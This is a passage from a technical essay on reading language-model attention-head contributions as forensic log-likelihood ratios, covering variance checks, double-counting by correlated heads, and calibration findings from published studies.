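where $p^0$ is the probability before this training. Suppose that on a certain kind of question "Yes" is right 60 percent of the time, and the original model correctly gives it 60 percent, or log-odds of 0.41. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so "Yes" earns 0.6 on average and "No" earns 0.4. If $\beta$ is 0.1, training adds 2 nats, and the model now says "Yes" 92 percent of the time. The extra 2 nats will appear somewhere in the chart, but they are not evidence. The model has no more information about the answer than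 before, and it says "Yes" more often because that pays better.

### One head treated as a score

To see what the fifth premise demands of a single bar, take one head and treat its direct contribution $c$ as a forensic score. The hypothesis is that the true answer is "Yes", for questions drawn from a fixed set. Suppose that $c$ is normally distributed with a mean of +1 when the answer is "Yes" and −1 when it is "No", and that its standard deviation $s$ is the same in both cases. The log likelihood ratio is

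$$\frac{(c+1)^2-(c-1)^2}{2s^2}=\frac{2c}{s^2}$$

With a standard deviation of 1, the log likelihood ratio is $2c$, so a bar of 1.6 provides 3.2 nats of evidence. With a standard deviation of 2, it is $0.5c$, and the same bar provides 0.8 nats. The bar equals its log likelihood ratio only if the standard deviation is $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41.

Turing's variance check, which requires the variance of a normally distributed weight to be twice its mean, gives the same result. The table's means and variances are for questions whose true answer is "Yes", and a converted bar is the original bar multiplied by $2/s^2$.

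| Standard deviation | Log likelihood ratio | Raw bar: mean, variance | Converted bar: mean, variance | $C_{llr}$ of raw bar | $C_{llr}$ of converted bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2c$ | 1, 1 | 2, 4 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 1.41 | $c$ | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | $0.5c$ | 1, 4 | 0.5, 1 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

The raw bar understates the evidence in the first row and overstates it in the last. Every converted bar passes the check. The difference between the last two columns is the calibration loss. Conversion does not change the sign of any bar, so it can't reduce how often the head's bar supports the wrong answer. With a standard deviation of 1, the head's bar is positive on 16 percent of the "No" questions before and after conversion.

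The strength of the evidence also depends on the choice of questions. If the head responds consistently to questions about divisibility but erratically to other yes-or-no questions, its standard deviation might be 1 on the first set and 2 on a mixed set. The same bar of 1.6 would then provide 3.2 nats of evidence to an observer who knows the question is about divisibility, but only 0.8 nats to one who doesn't.

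If a second head copies the first exactly, with a standard deviation of 1, its bar provides no new information, so the correct total is still $2c$. The next table compares this pair with two heads, with bars $c_1$ and $c_2$, that vary independently given the answer.

| Two heads | Sum of the bars | Mean, variance | Variance check | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, raw bars | $2c$ | 2, 4 | Passes | $2c$ |
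| Copies, converted bars | $4c$ | 4, 16 | Fails | $2c$ |
| Independent, raw bars | $c_1+c_2$ | 2, 2 | Fails | $2c_1+2c_2$ |
| Independent, converted bars | $2c_1+2c_2$ | 4, 8 | Passes | $2c_1+2c_2$ |

The first row is a serious problem for the fifth premise. The total log-odds are exactly right, so testing the model's answers would reveal no fault. But each bar is only half the weight of evidence that its head's output provides alone. Converting each bar separately corrects the individual weights but doubles the total. The Regulator warns examiners about this kind of double-counting when they combine findings.

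Partial copying falls in between. If the two heads have a correlation of $\rho$ given each answer, the correct total is

$$\frac{2(c_1+c_2)}{1+\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, each bar must be multiplied by 1.33 to make the total correct, but by 2 to show its own weight.

In the last row, all the requirements hold at once. If a network's heads are independent given the answer and their bars are normally distributed, as they are here, training to minimize cross-entropy pushes each head's output toward the size at which its bar is a correct weight. The constant terms can still move from one bar to another. The fifth premise is therefore possible for a trained network, but it requires the heads to be independent given the answer, which the analyst would have to demonstrate.

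To run these tests on a real head, an analyst must choose a set of questions with known answers before looking at the bars, then use half to fit the conversion and half to check it. If the fitted slope is close to 1 and the constant is close to 0, the raw bar already behaves like a log likelihood ratio on those questions. The analyst can then repeat the regression with all the bars together. If the slopes change, the bars overlap.

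### Calibration of language models

There is some evidence that the totals can be calibrated. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. When a model gave an answer a 70 percent probability, that answer was right about 70 percent of the time.

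Post-training can make a model's confidence a poorer match for its accuracy. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the average gap between the two on a set of multiple-choice exam questions rose from 0.7 percentage points before post-training to 7.4 afterward. These models are now several generations old, and newer training methods may have better or worse effects.

The average gap is usually called the expected calibration error, or ECE. Forensic papers use the same abbreviation for empirical cross-entropy, a generalization of $C_{llr}$ to other prior odds, so the two kinds of ECE are not comparable.

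Even a perfectly calibrated probability includes the prior. If 90 percent of the questions in a set have the answer "Yes", a model that always gives "Yes" a probability of 90 percent is calibrated. A chart of contributions will divide its log-odds of 2.2 among the components, although the output gives no evidence about any particular question.

Kadavath and colleagues also found that dividing all the logits by 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of their post-trained models. This division converts scores to ratios using a single slope for the whole model. If the model that answered the question about 91 needed the same correction, its log-odds of 2.0 would become 0.8, a probability of 69 percent instead of 88, and the late heads' bar would shrink from 1.6 to 0.64. Because the correction divides every bar by the same number, it can't fix both a bar that understates its head's evidence and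 one that overstates it.
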